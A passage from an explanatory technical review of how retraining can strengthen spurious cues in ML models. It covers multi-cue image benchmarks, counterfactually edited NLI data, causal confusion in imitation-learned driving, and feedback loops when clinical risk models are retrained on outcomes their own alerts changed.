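Kazoom and colleagues also prove that training on failures weakens shortcuts if, on average, ordinary examples move the model's parameters towards the shortcut and failures do not. They assume both conditions without proving them, but the cow and camel numbers show when the conditions are likely to hold.

For a model that always follows the background, failures clearly push against the shortcut, because the background is misleading in all of them. Other models also get some aligned examples wrong, perhaps because the picture is dark, and training on those pushes the model towards the background. If each failure pushes about equally hard and aligned examples outnumber counterexamples by 19 to 1, the failures push against the shortcut overall only if

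$$\text{error rate on counterexamples} > 19 \times \text{error rate on aligned examples}$$

The chest X-ray network from the first section would meet this condition, since its error rates of 60.4% and 1.8% give a ratio of about 34, but a partly repaired model might not. Suppose a model got 20% of counterexamples and 2% of aligned examples wrong, and 5% of field photographs were counterexamples. Among 10,000 photographs, it would fail on 100 with a misleading background and 190 whose background matched the label. Fine-tuning on those 290 failures alone would push the model back towards relying on the background. Adding them to the old training data would still raise the share of counterexamples, because they make up 34% of the failures, but each round of collection would help less as the model improved.

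The assumption that ordinary examples reinforce the shortcut is plausible early in training, when relying on the cue reduces the loss on most of them. Once training on them has converged, their gradients roughly cancel, so the parameters stop moving. Any weakening of the shortcut must then come from failures whose gradients push against it.

The proof also sets no limit on how strong the push against the shortcut can be, so it doesn't distinguish between removing a shortcut and reversing it. The main experiments used four generated failures for every original example. In the cow and camel problem, if all the failures were counterexamples, that ratio would make the background misleading in 81% of the training set, and "grass means camel" would fit the training set better than "grass means cow", the shortcut the developer was trying to remove.

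## When does retraining make a model rely more on spurious cues?

Retraining can make a model rely less on one spurious cue but more on another. It can also increase reliance on the cue that caused the failures if the new data contain the same correlation. Both effects can occur even when the developer keeps the original training data. A model retrained on failures alone may learn the reverse of the original spurious rule.

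### Correcting one cue out of several

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a set of pictures called UrbanCars to test what happens when a model can use two cues. Each picture shows a car in the middle, a background and another object to the car's right. The model has to decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Urban cars usually appear in places like alleys, next to objects like fire hydrants, and country cars in places like forest roads, next to objects like cows. Each cue matches the car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of the other, so both match in 90.25% and both are misleading in only 0.25%.

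The team compared standard training with several ways of correcting it. One was to discard pictures until matching and misleading examples of a cue were equally common. Another, Just Train Twice, resembles retraining on failures. It trains a first model for one or two passes through the data, then trains a second with extra weight on the pictures the first got wrong. The table shows accuracy on the usual mix of pictures and the change in percentage points when cues were misleading.

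| Training | Usual mix | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Balanced by background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced by object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced by both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Just Train Twice, after one pass | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, after two passes | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
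| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Balancing the backgrounds stopped misleading backgrounds from lowering accuracy, but the drop for misleading objects more than tripled. Balancing the objects instead reduced the drop for misleading objects and increased it for misleading backgrounds. The loss of training pictures helps explain this. Out of 10,000 pictures, 500 have a misleading background. Balancing the backgrounds keeps those and about 500 of the others. The object still matches the car in 95% of the remaining pictures, so it is as good a cue as before, but the number of pictures with a misleading object falls from 500 to about 50. Balancing both cues avoids the problem but leaves only about 100 pictures, which probably explains the low accuracy on the usual mix.

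The effect of Just Train Twice depended on how long the first model trained before its mistakes were collected. After one pass through the training data, a standard network's answers agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and with the object in 60.6%. Its mistakes therefore mostly revealed the background cue, and giving them extra weight in retraining reduced reliance on the background. After two passes, the answers agreed with each cue about 71% of the time. Retraining on those mistakes reduced the accuracy drop from misleading objects but made the drop from misleading backgrounds larger than under standard training. A deployed model's failures may also reveal mainly the cue it relies on most.

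Even a change that isn't aimed at any cue can make a model rely more on spurious cues. CutMix, a common technique that pastes part of one training image into another, increased the drop for misleading backgrounds to 45.0 points.

#### Losing the support of another cue

A larger drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean that the network relies more on the remaining cue. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains why with a linear model in which each feature provides independent evidence. Suppose the model reads the car's shape correctly 90% of the time, which gives odds of 9 to 1, while the two cues, the background and the object, each give odds of 19 to 1. If only the background is misleading, the two cues cancel out and the model answers correctly from the shape. If a repair stops the model from using the object, the background outweighs the shape by 19 to 9 and the model gets the picture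 wrong, even though it gives the background the same weight as before.

In general, a feature that matches the label with probability $p$ has strength $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the core feature is clear, the model answers correctly when

$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{matching cues}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading cues}} s_j > 0$$

where the sums include only the cues that the model still uses. Removing a matching cue lowers the total, so some pictures that the model used to get right may now go wrong. But when every cue is misleading, removing one can only raise the total. In the UrbanCars table, the drop for pictures with two misleading cues likewise became smaller under every correction.

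The table also allows a rough check on whether reliance on each cue shifted. Averaged over matching and misleading backgrounds, a misleading object lowered the standard network's accuracy by about 33 percentage points. After the team balanced the backgrounds, it lowered accuracy by about 38 points, so the object's overall influence grew only a little. A misleading background lowered accuracy by about 37 points under standard training and by about 64 after the team balanced the objects, which looks like a real increase in reliance.

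Alavi tested the theory on simulated data, and it correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in accuracy. However, when the corrected cue was randomised in only half of the training examples, just 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the model could still partly rely on the old cue.

#### Watermarks in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a cue in ImageNet that nobody had added on purpose. Many of the training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently the names of carton factories or their contacts, but none of the validation pictures of cartons do. When they put a similar watermark on every validation picture, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tested, including some trained on billions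 of pictures.

They then refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures altered to weaken one cue at a time. Before refitting, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points. Altering either textures or backgrounds increased this gain to 36 points, while adding watermarks to random training pictures reduced it to 14.

This is much weaker evidence of a shift than the UrbanCars results. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the difference between 30 and 36 points is three pictures of cartons. Across all classes, the accuracy lost to the watermark changed by only about half a point, and it shrank slightly when the team altered the backgrounds.

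#### Correcting several cues together

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate final layer on each type of altered picture and another on unaltered ones. An additional classifier predicts which type a new picture most resembles, and the network weights the final layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced all three drops to less than 6 points. On ImageNet, it reduced the watermark's effect on cartons to 10 points and lowered reliance on backgrounds and textures. But the developer has to know the cues and be able to alter each one.

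Alavi tries to find the spurious cues from the model's mistakes. It compares images the model gets wrong or is unsure about with images it easily gets right, and uses language and vision models to suggest how their contexts differ. It then edits each suspected cue, keeps the edits that change the model's score more than irrelevant edits do, and retrains the model on them. When it could use the exact editing tools used to build the benchmarks, Alavi did better on Waterbirds and UrbanCars than methods that had labels for the cues. With edits from an image generator, it improved on standard training in five of six benchmarks but did worse than with the exact edits.

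Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, try to avoid identifying the cues. They trained networks on pictures with an informative background, an informative watermark or both. When the cues were later random, networks trained with only the background cue did worst, those with only the watermark did better, and those with both fell in between. They infer that removing a weak cue could make a model rely more on a strong one. But they compared separately trained networks and did not remove a cue from a network that had already learned both.

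Zhao and colleagues first train a model with an extra penalty for confident mistakes. They then train a second model on the first model's outputs, hiding random parts of the second model's attention, the weights that determine which words or parts of a picture it uses. This prevents it from concentrating on one place. They report better results on text and image data that differ from the training data, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary data.

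### Edits that change too few features

Developers can create counterexamples by asking people to change a text just enough to alter its correct label. For example, if a woman's two children are eating pizza, "the two children are eating something" must be true, but "the two children are drinking something" contradicts it. Only the verb changes, so a model should learn to rely on the verb rather than on the words the two sentences share.

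The trouble is that some of the rest does matter. A worker could also have changed "two" to "three". If workers nearly always change the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, just like a spurious cue, and the model learns to ignore it too. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyse this with a linear model that has core features and a cue of equal total strength. Let $m$, between 0 and 1, be the share of the core features' strength that lies in the ones workers edit. The error is the average squared difference from an ideal model that uses every core feature and ignores the cue, measured where the cue no longer predicts the label:

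$$\text{error without edits} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{error with edits} = \frac{1-m}{2(1+m)}$$

If workers edit every core feature, $m$ is 1 and the error disappears. If $m$ is 0.25, the error is 0.30, nearly twice as high as without edits. The edits still remove the model's reliance on the cue, but the loss of the other core features outweighs that benefit.

Training on the edited data is worse than training without edits whenever $m$ is below 0.5. Joshi and He put this threshold at about 0.77, but their proof omits the correlation between the edited and unedited core features, both of which follow the label. The formula above includes that correlation. Their conclusion still holds, but the edits need to cover less than their paper suggests.

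An experiment tested this idea by fine-tuning RoBERTa on 1,400 sentence pairs from SNLI. One training set had only unedited pairs. In each of the others, half the pairs were originals and half were edited copies, all with the same type of edit. The table shows accuracy on different types of edit.

| Training data | Tested on insertions | Tested on replaced words | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
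| Ordinary pairs | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Insertions | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 76.4% | 77.1% | 66.8% |

Models did well on the type of edit they had trained on, but on other types they often did worse than the model trained on ordinary data. Replaced phrases were an exception, probably because that category covers many kinds of change. The negation test had only 80 examples, so its figures are less certain. In a larger experiment with 7,000 examples, 10% of them edited, most of the harm disappeared, presumably because the ordinary examples kept the other core features useful.

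#### Edits that strengthen an existing cue

Edits can also strengthen a correlation already in the data. The edits to SNLI made words like "not" more strongly associated with contradiction. Models trained on the edited data got 49.6% right on sentences with the added phrase "and false is not true", compared with 57.5% for models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. On natural sentences that contained a negation but were not contradictions, the models trained on edited data got 55.7% right and the others got 63.3%.

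The edited data also strengthened the link between shared words and the label "follows from the first sentence". It is unclear whether this changed the models, because both kinds of model got less than 10% right on the test for reliance on shared words.

An error in an edit can do more damage than a narrow choice of edits. Alavi considers edits that should leave the label unchanged, such as a new background. Suppose an automatic check accepts an edit that accidentally changed the animal too, so the image keeps a label that is now wrong. If a remaining cue matches the label in every example, and the core feature matches it in every example but this one, a linear model that fits all the data may rely entirely on the cue. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one such error reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A single genuine counterexample to the cue is enough to give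 the core feature some weight again, and a penalty on large weights also makes the model less sensitive to errors.

#### Why some experiments found a benefit

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton collected the SNLI edits for a 2020 conference paper to help models separate core features from spurious ones. According to Joshi and He, Kaushik and others later supported this idea with a similar linear model. Kaushik and others also found that adding noise to the edited words hurt a classifier more than adding noise elsewhere, so the edits seem to mark words that matter. Other researchers found no benefit for natural language inference.

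Joshi and He offer several explanations for the mixed results, including that workers tend to repeat the same edits. When Joshi and He kept the number of examples at 1,400 but included more types of edit, models became more accurate on MultiNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs. When they added more data without controlling the types, edited data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples, because ordinary data keep adding new core features as the collection grows.

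The effect of training on edited data also depends on the model. BERT did about equally well on MultiNLI when trained on edited data (60.2%) and ordinary data (59.7%). RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, did worse with edited data (70.0%) than with ordinary data (73.8%). A stronger model may already learn enough from the few counterexamples in ordinary data that narrow edits add little.

### Driving models that stay still

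More data of the same kind can also make a model rely more on a shortcut. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks to copy an expert driving program in a simulator. Each network received a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". Some of the cars driven by these networks stopped and never moved again.

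The cause was a correlation between standing still and not pressing the accelerator. The simulator recorded ten frames a second, so a 30-second wait at a red light would produce 300 frames. In all but the last, the right action is to stay stopped. A network can therefore copy the expert almost perfectly during the wait by using the car's speed and ignoring the light. The same rule keeps the car from moving again after it has stopped for any reason.

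The team trained networks on between 2 and 100 hours of driving and counted how often a run failed because the car stood still for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. These failures became more common with more data. In most scenarios, training on only 10 hours produced the best driving. The table compares two of the networks on empty roads. Its timeouts include standstills and runs that were too slow for other reasons.

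| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| New town, familiar weather | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town, new weather | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |

The extra data greatly hurt performance in a new town with new weather but helped slightly in the same town with familiar weather. Results also varied widely between networks that differed only in their random seeds. The general trend is more convincing because a separate set of networks without pretraining also produced more standstills with more data, on average over four training runs.

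Codevilla and colleagues suggest that the variety of the recordings grew too slowly compared with the number of examples of the most common behaviour. All 100 hours came from one small town, so more hours mostly repeated similar situations. They did not test this explanation by adding more varied recordings. A larger collection may also contain more scenes that are hard to judge from the image, where the car's speed is an easier cue to use.

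Doubling the data doesn't remove such a correlation from language models either. For models trained on people's preferences between two answers, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) traces reliance on a spurious feature to the distribution of the comparisons, which doesn't change when the developer collects more comparisons from it.

As a partial fix, Codevilla and colleagues made the network also predict the car's speed from the image. This encouraged it to learn visual signs of how fast the car should go, such as traffic lights and free space ahead. On empty roads in a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90%, but some cars still got stuck. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) instead selects the inputs it identifies as causes of the expert's actions, and reports more than 75% fewer standstill problems in the same simulator.

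### When more information makes imitation worse

A model may drive better without knowing the car's speed, even though a driver needs the speed to decide how hard to brake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a camera that can see both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on in nearly every frame where the driver is braking, so a model can learn to brake when the light is on. On the road, that model never starts braking, because the light comes on only after it has braked.

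The model would still do well on held-out recordings, because the expert's braking turns on the light in those recordings too. The correlation breaks only when the model's own actions determine its inputs.

de Haan and colleagues tested this on two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the model's input. The previous action usually predicts the next one, so it is a convenient cue. With this extra information, the models needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In the game Pong, the model with the extra information had a lower validation loss but scored fewer points.

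An earlier driving experiment they cite shows the same pattern. It compared a network given only the current scene with one also given the car's recent positions.

| Network | Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent positions | 0.834 | 144.9 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Current scene only | 0.989 | 269.0 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

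The network with more information drove worse, although it predicted the recordings better. Misleading correlations may not be the only reason. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that each additional input makes the training data cover a smaller share of the possible situations, so the car is more likely to encounter a situation the data barely cover.

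#### Finding the inputs that matter

De Haan and colleagues propose to fix this by finding out which inputs the expert actually uses. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so it learns a way of acting for every subset. Then they let it act in the environment with different subsets and favour those with which it earns the highest rewards. Alternatively, they ask the expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions differ most between subsets.

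Trying out subsets of the inputs worked within tens of runs on the two control tasks, correctly excluding the previous action. It also restored performance in two of the three Atari games and improved it in the third. Asking the expert worked on the control tasks but not on the Atari games. DAgger, in which the expert labels situations the learner has reached, needed hundreds of labels on one control task and tens of thousands on the other to reach similar rewards. Hiding inputs at random during training, without then choosing among them, helped less.

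The researchers had added most of these cues themselves, and the method works best when each input describes one thing, whereas an ordinary camera image mixes everything together. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) applies a related method to a robot whose network turns its images into arrays of 153,600 numbers, far too many to try every subset. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids searching through subsets by assuming that the previous action is the cue, and it needs no new driving or play during training. That makes it simpler, but it won't help with other cues. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a bowl always stands next to the cup that a robot has to pick up, and the robot may learn to locate the cup by looking for the bowl.

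### How to recognise each problem

If correcting one cue has exposed a second, accuracy falls on examples where only the second cue is misleading. Worst-group accuracy may improve at the same time, so a developer needs separate results for each combination of cues. To find out whether the model gives the second cue more weight after the repair, the developer can change only that cue and compare how far the model's score for the right answer moves before and after the repair. Counting changed answers is not enough, because in the calculation with odds of 9 to 1 and 19 to 1, changing the background alters more answers after the repair even though its weight is the same.

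When the added examples are too narrow, the model improves on examples made in the same way but gets worse on others. A fair test compares it with a model trained on an equal number of ordinary examples. Developers can often find a cue that the additions have strengthened by counting labels before training. For example, if 60% of sentences with "not" were contradictions in the old data and 75% are in the new data, the additions have made "not" more predictive of contradiction.

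When a model is trained by imitation, the clearest sign that it relies more on a spurious cue is that its predictions on recordings improve while its behaviour in use gets worse. If it stands still for long periods or repeats its previous action, this suggests that the cue is its own past behaviour. The developer can test this by training another version without the suspected input, such as speed or recent positions, and letting both versions drive. If the version without that input drives better, more recordings of the same kind are unlikely to solve the problem.

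## What happens when the model's decisions change the data it is retrained on?

When a model predicts something that has not happened yet, people may act on the prediction and change the outcome. If the developer then retrains the model on those outcomes, the retraining itself can create a spurious correlation.

Suppose a hospital's warning system flags patients whose blood tests show a danger sign. Without treatment, 40 out of 100 patients with the sign die. When doctors treat the flagged patients, 10 out of 100 die. A model trained on the new records will estimate these patients' risk of death at 10%. If 15% of patients without the sign die, the sign will even seem to protect people.

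The 10% estimate is accurate for patients who get the treatment, but it is a bad guide to who needs treatment, because the sign is associated with survival only while the alerts continue. If the hospital flags only patients whose estimated risk is above 20%, the new model won't flag these patients, doctors won't treat them, and their death rate will return to 40 in 100.

Collecting failures makes the problem worse. Of the 100 flagged patients, 90 survived, so a failure log could list all 90 as false alarms. Sixty of them would have survived anyway, but the other 30 survived because of the warning. The log doesn't separate the two groups, so retraining on all 90 as mistakes teaches the model to ignore the sign.

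Doctors can cause the same problem without a model. *Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* describes a high-risk patient who avoids kidney injury because a doctor gives extra fluids. The training data then link that patient's history to a good outcome, and according to the paper, neither internal nor external validation can detect the resulting bias.

### Repeated retraining

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed what happens when a hospital keeps replacing a risk score with one trained on the latest outcomes. The first score estimates the risk when no score is in use. Each later score estimates the risk after doctors have acted on the score before it. If $r_t$ is the estimate from version $t$ for a given kind of patient, then

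$$r_{t+1} = h(r_t)$$

where $h$ is a decreasing function, because a higher score leads to more treatment and so to fewer deaths. There is exactly one estimate that retraining would leave unchanged. If $h$ has a slope of −1 or steeper at that point, the estimates end up alternating between two values. If $h$ is shallow enough, they settle down.

The example with 100 patients can have either outcome, depending on how doctors use the risk estimates. In the table, "all or nothing" means that doctors treat everyone whose estimated risk is above 20% and nobody else. "Proportional" means that they give more treatment to patients with higher estimated risk, so that $r_{t+1} = 0.40 - 0.75\,r_t$.

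| Version | Estimate, all or nothing | Deaths per 100 | Estimate, proportional | Deaths per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10 | 40% | 10 |
| 2 | 10% | 40 | 10% | 32.5 |
| 3 | 40% | 10 | 32.5% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 10% | 40 | 15.6% | 28.3 |
| Long run | alternates | 25 on average | 22.9% | 22.9 |

In both cases more patients die than if the hospital had kept the first version. With proportional treatment, the score eventually looks perfect because it predicts a 22.9% death rate and 22.9% die. The first version would look badly wrong because it predicts 40% and only 10% die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* makes a related point about models that a hospital deploys once and never updates. Such a model can do harm even though its measured performance does not decline, and a decline in its ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients may mean that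 it is helping.

Each version in the table is trained only on the latest records, as Liley and colleagues assume. Keeping the old records would delay the problem. In the all-or-nothing case, the combined estimate would fall to 25% after one round and 20% after two, and the alerts would stop only then.

The analysis also covers causes of risk that doctors can remove. Suppose a score shows that a drug makes emergency admission more likely, so doctors take patients off it. A new score trained on the original prescriptions and the later admissions will underestimate the drug's danger. Liley and colleagues prove that a better method of fitting the score can lead to worse measured performance after deployment, so a hospital might reject a real improvement.

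This is mathematics rather than evidence from hospitals, where it is hard to tell why outcomes differ from predictions. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) tracked a score that predicts readmission at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In the last year of data, actual readmissions may have started to fall relative to predicted ones. They note that this could mean either better care or a less accurate score. Retraining would be reasonable if the score had become less accurate, but if care had improved, retraining could remove a useful signal.

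### When wrong predictions become labels

A wrong prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model in intensive care wrongly rates a patient as terminally ill, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. The prediction then looks correct in the records. If 100 of 1,000 patients would have died anyway, and the model wrongly flags 10% of the other 900, who then die for the same reason, the records will show 190 deaths, 90 of them due to the model's mistakes.

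Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used real intensive care records to simulate retraining a model on data that its own decisions had changed. When the simulated doctors always followed the model, its false alarm rate grew uncontrollably with repeated updates.

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) then examined what makes the problem better or worse. Their main test used about 31,000 records to predict death within 48 hours. They trained models on the earliest years of data and updated them every year up to 2019. In most runs they assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm entered the records as a death.

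The models deteriorated less when only some false alarms became labels. The team compared a model that had a 20% false alarm rate, with half of its false alarms entering the records, to one that had a 10% rate, with all of them entering. Both started with about the same number of wrong labels, but the first did considerably better over time. Raising the alarm threshold to lower the false alarm rate removes only borderline mistakes, while correcting half of the mistakes at random also removes some that the model was confident about.

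On a separate dataset about incomes, update frequency made no significant difference when the team kept all the old data. When they dropped older data, frequent updates did much more harm, because wrong labels made up a larger share of what remained. Large networks also deteriorated faster than simple models at a 20% false alarm rate, which fits the earlier evidence on memorisation.

These labels are also hard to clean up. None of the three methods the team used to find suspect labels did better than chance on credit data. The wrong labels follow the model's rule, like the more damaging label errors in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment.

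Adam and colleagues deliberately simulated full automation, and few hospitals work that way. They also left out correct warnings that save patients.

### Simulations closer to hospital practice

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated those successful warnings with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one test, a model predicted death after admission to intensive care. The team divided the records into ten periods, relabeled some correctly predicted deaths as survivals, and retrained the model after each period.

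Even when only 5% of correct warnings saved the patient, one round of retraining lowered the model's AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the alarm threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors who set off a false alarm rose from 56% to 73%. Performance stabilised after another round or so.

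This effect is surprisingly large for so few changed outcomes, and part of it may have another cause. To represent neglect, the simulation also recorded deaths for up to 1% of the patients whose survival the model had correctly predicted. If 100 of 1,000 patients died, that would add about 4 wrong labels, roughly as many as there were successful warnings. However, Vaid and colleagues report that retraining can impair a model even when neglect is not simulated.

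One model can also contaminate the data used to train another. When a system for predicting kidney injury prevented 18 of 1,074 deaths, a new model trained to predict death gave false alarms for 42% of survivors instead of 37%.

The evidence closest to practice comes from CHARTwatch, a system used since October 2020 to predict which patients will deteriorate on the wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Colacci, Adam and colleagues, in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (2025), surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts, and used the results to choose realistic values for a retraining experiment. In the setting that most closely matched CHARTwatch, 10% of warnings changed the outcome.

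Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time. This effect is much milder than the one Vaid and colleagues found, although more of the warnings were effective. It isn't clear why the results differ, because the patients, models and outcomes were also different. The study is also small, and its retraining was an experiment rather than a record of successive versions in clinical use. Still, it suggests that a hospital should measure how often its own alerts change outcomes before assuming that retraining is either safe or ruinous.

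### Retraining on a model's own answers

A model's answers can become training data even if nobody acts on them. Suppose a model using the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" labels 1,000 new photographs, 50 of which are counterexamples. It labels a cow on sand as a camel, so the photograph enters the training set as an example that fits the rule. The background now matches the label in all 1,000 photographs, and the log contains no failures.

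Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when this kind of retraining stays under control. In each round, people label $m$ new examples and the current model labels $k$. The developer adds both to the old data and trains a new model. Suppose that training never produces a model whose answers are more than $\delta$ more biased than its training data, and that $\delta$ doesn't grow as the dataset does. Then, however many rounds there are,

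$$\text{added bias} \;\le\; \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The added bias is at most $5\delta$ if the model labels 80% of the new examples and at most $2\delta$ if it labels half, but there is no limit if the model labels all of them. These limits apply only to bias beyond that of the human-labelled data, so a spurious correlation already in those data can remain.

How the model chooses its answers affects $\delta$. Suppose two thirds of the health workers in a set of pictures are nurses and the rest are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels everyone a nurse, which makes the next training set even more skewed toward nurses. A model that randomly answers "nurse" two thirds of the time keeps the proportions stable, but it is right 56% of the time instead of 67%.

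The experiments included both stable and unstable cases. In a set of small pictures where half showed dogs, the share of "dog" answers rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even when the model labelled 80% of the new examples. Another experiment tested a model that describes who is doing what in a photograph, using activities for which about 70% of the labels were female. The initial model answered "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that share rose to 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, and to 95% when it labelled half. With a $\delta$ of about 20 percentage points, the formula offered no useful protection in either case.

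### Side effects of updating with sound labels

Some changes after an update are not caused by contaminated outcomes. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) retrained models that predict weeks with repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. It used existing records from 496 young people with type 1 diabetes, so the models could not have influenced the outcomes.

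Up to 7% of predictions changed between one version of the model and the next. Predictions changed frequently for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. A changed prediction may be a correction, but doctors may find it hard to trust a model whose predictions for the same patient change.

Training on all past data gave an average AUC of about 0.65. Training on only the latest batch gave about 0.61, no better than leaving the first model unchanged. The gap between boys and girls in the share of high-risk weeks that the model caught was 13 percentage points with the latest batch, 16 with all the data and 21 without retraining. For age, the latest batch gave the widest gap. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that using only the latest batch consistently widened differences between groups, but their figures support this for age and not for sex.

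### Remedies and their costs

#### Dropping influenced outcomes

The simplest remedy is to retrain without the patients whom the model flagged. In Adam and colleagues' simulations, this worked better than the more complicated methods. But in the example with the danger sign, it would remove every new patient with the sign, so the developer could never learn whether the sign had become more or less dangerous.

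Colacci and colleagues instead removed flagged patients who did not deteriorate, and found that this may help, but it can also overcorrect. Of the 100 patients with the sign, only the 10 who died would remain, so the estimated death rate would be 100%. Adding 100 old records, with 40 deaths, would lower the estimate to 45%, but the estimate would rise again with each round of retraining.

#### Recording who was influenced

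Most hospitals would have to drop every flagged patient from the retraining data because they don't know which alerts doctors acted on. Vaid and colleagues therefore recommend recording this, though they think hospitals would have to stop using their models until they could. They also gave the model an input showing whether doctors had acted on a prediction, but the model relied too heavily on it and did worse on later patients. Neither adding this input nor dropping patients fully restored performance.

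With good records, a developer can estimate what the risk would be without treatment. If a trial has shown that the treatment prevents three quarters of deaths, then 10 deaths among treated patients correspond to 40 without treatment. This method requires reliable knowledge of the treatment's effect, and it can make ordinary predictions less accurate. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) notes that models commonly estimate the effect of blood pressure drugs in the wrong direction, and that setting the effect to its true value makes predictions less accurate. The paper proposes one model for a patient's initial risk and another for later changes in treatment.

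Comparing treated with untreated patients is not enough if doctors choose whom to treat. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) warns that using only untreated cases can introduce selection bias. At St. Michael's, whether clinicians agreed with an alert was associated with what they did next, so the patients they acted on were probably not a random sample.

#### Leaving some cases without the model's advice

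Liley and colleagues suggest not calculating a score for a randomly chosen group of patients. The outcomes of these patients show the risk without the model's influence, but the patients lose any benefit from the model. If the hospital held out 10 of the 100 patients with the sign, and doctors didn't notice the sign themselves, about 4 of the 10 would die instead of 1. A risk estimate from 10 patients would typically be wrong by about 15 percentage points. Holding out 100 patients would reduce the error to about 5 points, but about 30 more patients would die than if the model had scored them.

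A hospital can instead use the control group from an existing randomised trial, or pause the intervention for a while. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) describes a method that doesn't require deliberately withholding advice. It compares patients just above the alert threshold with similar patients just below it. This shows how much the alerts help near the threshold, but not what would happen to the sickest patients without treatment.

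#### Independent labels

If a model influences people's judgement rather than the outcome itself, those people can record their opinion before they see the model's answer. Adam and colleagues suggest doing this for a random sample of patients, because asking about every patient would disrupt clinical work. The developer can then leave cases out of the retraining data if the clinicians' opinions suggest that the prediction was unreliable. If a model learns from public data, its developers can mark its output so that they can recognise it later. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers did this with machine translations.

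Independent labels work well for questions that already have an answer, such as whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart, but they cannot show whether a patient who survived after treatment would have died without it.

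## Which updates do better than fine-tuning on the failures?

Instead of fine-tuning the whole model on its failures, a developer with reliable labels can give likely counterexamples extra weight in a new round of training, refit only the last layer, delete the training examples that drive the failures, or edit the model's parameters directly. Several of these methods have raised worst-group accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. But most experiments compare them with standard training rather than with fine-tuning on failures, so it is often unclear how much better they are.

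### Training twice

Just Train Twice, the method that gives extra weight to a first model's errors, comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021). It is a way to find likely counterexamples in the training data without labels for the cue. If $E$ is the list of training examples that the first model gets wrong and $\lambda$ the extra weight, the second model minimises

$$\sum_{i \notin E} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

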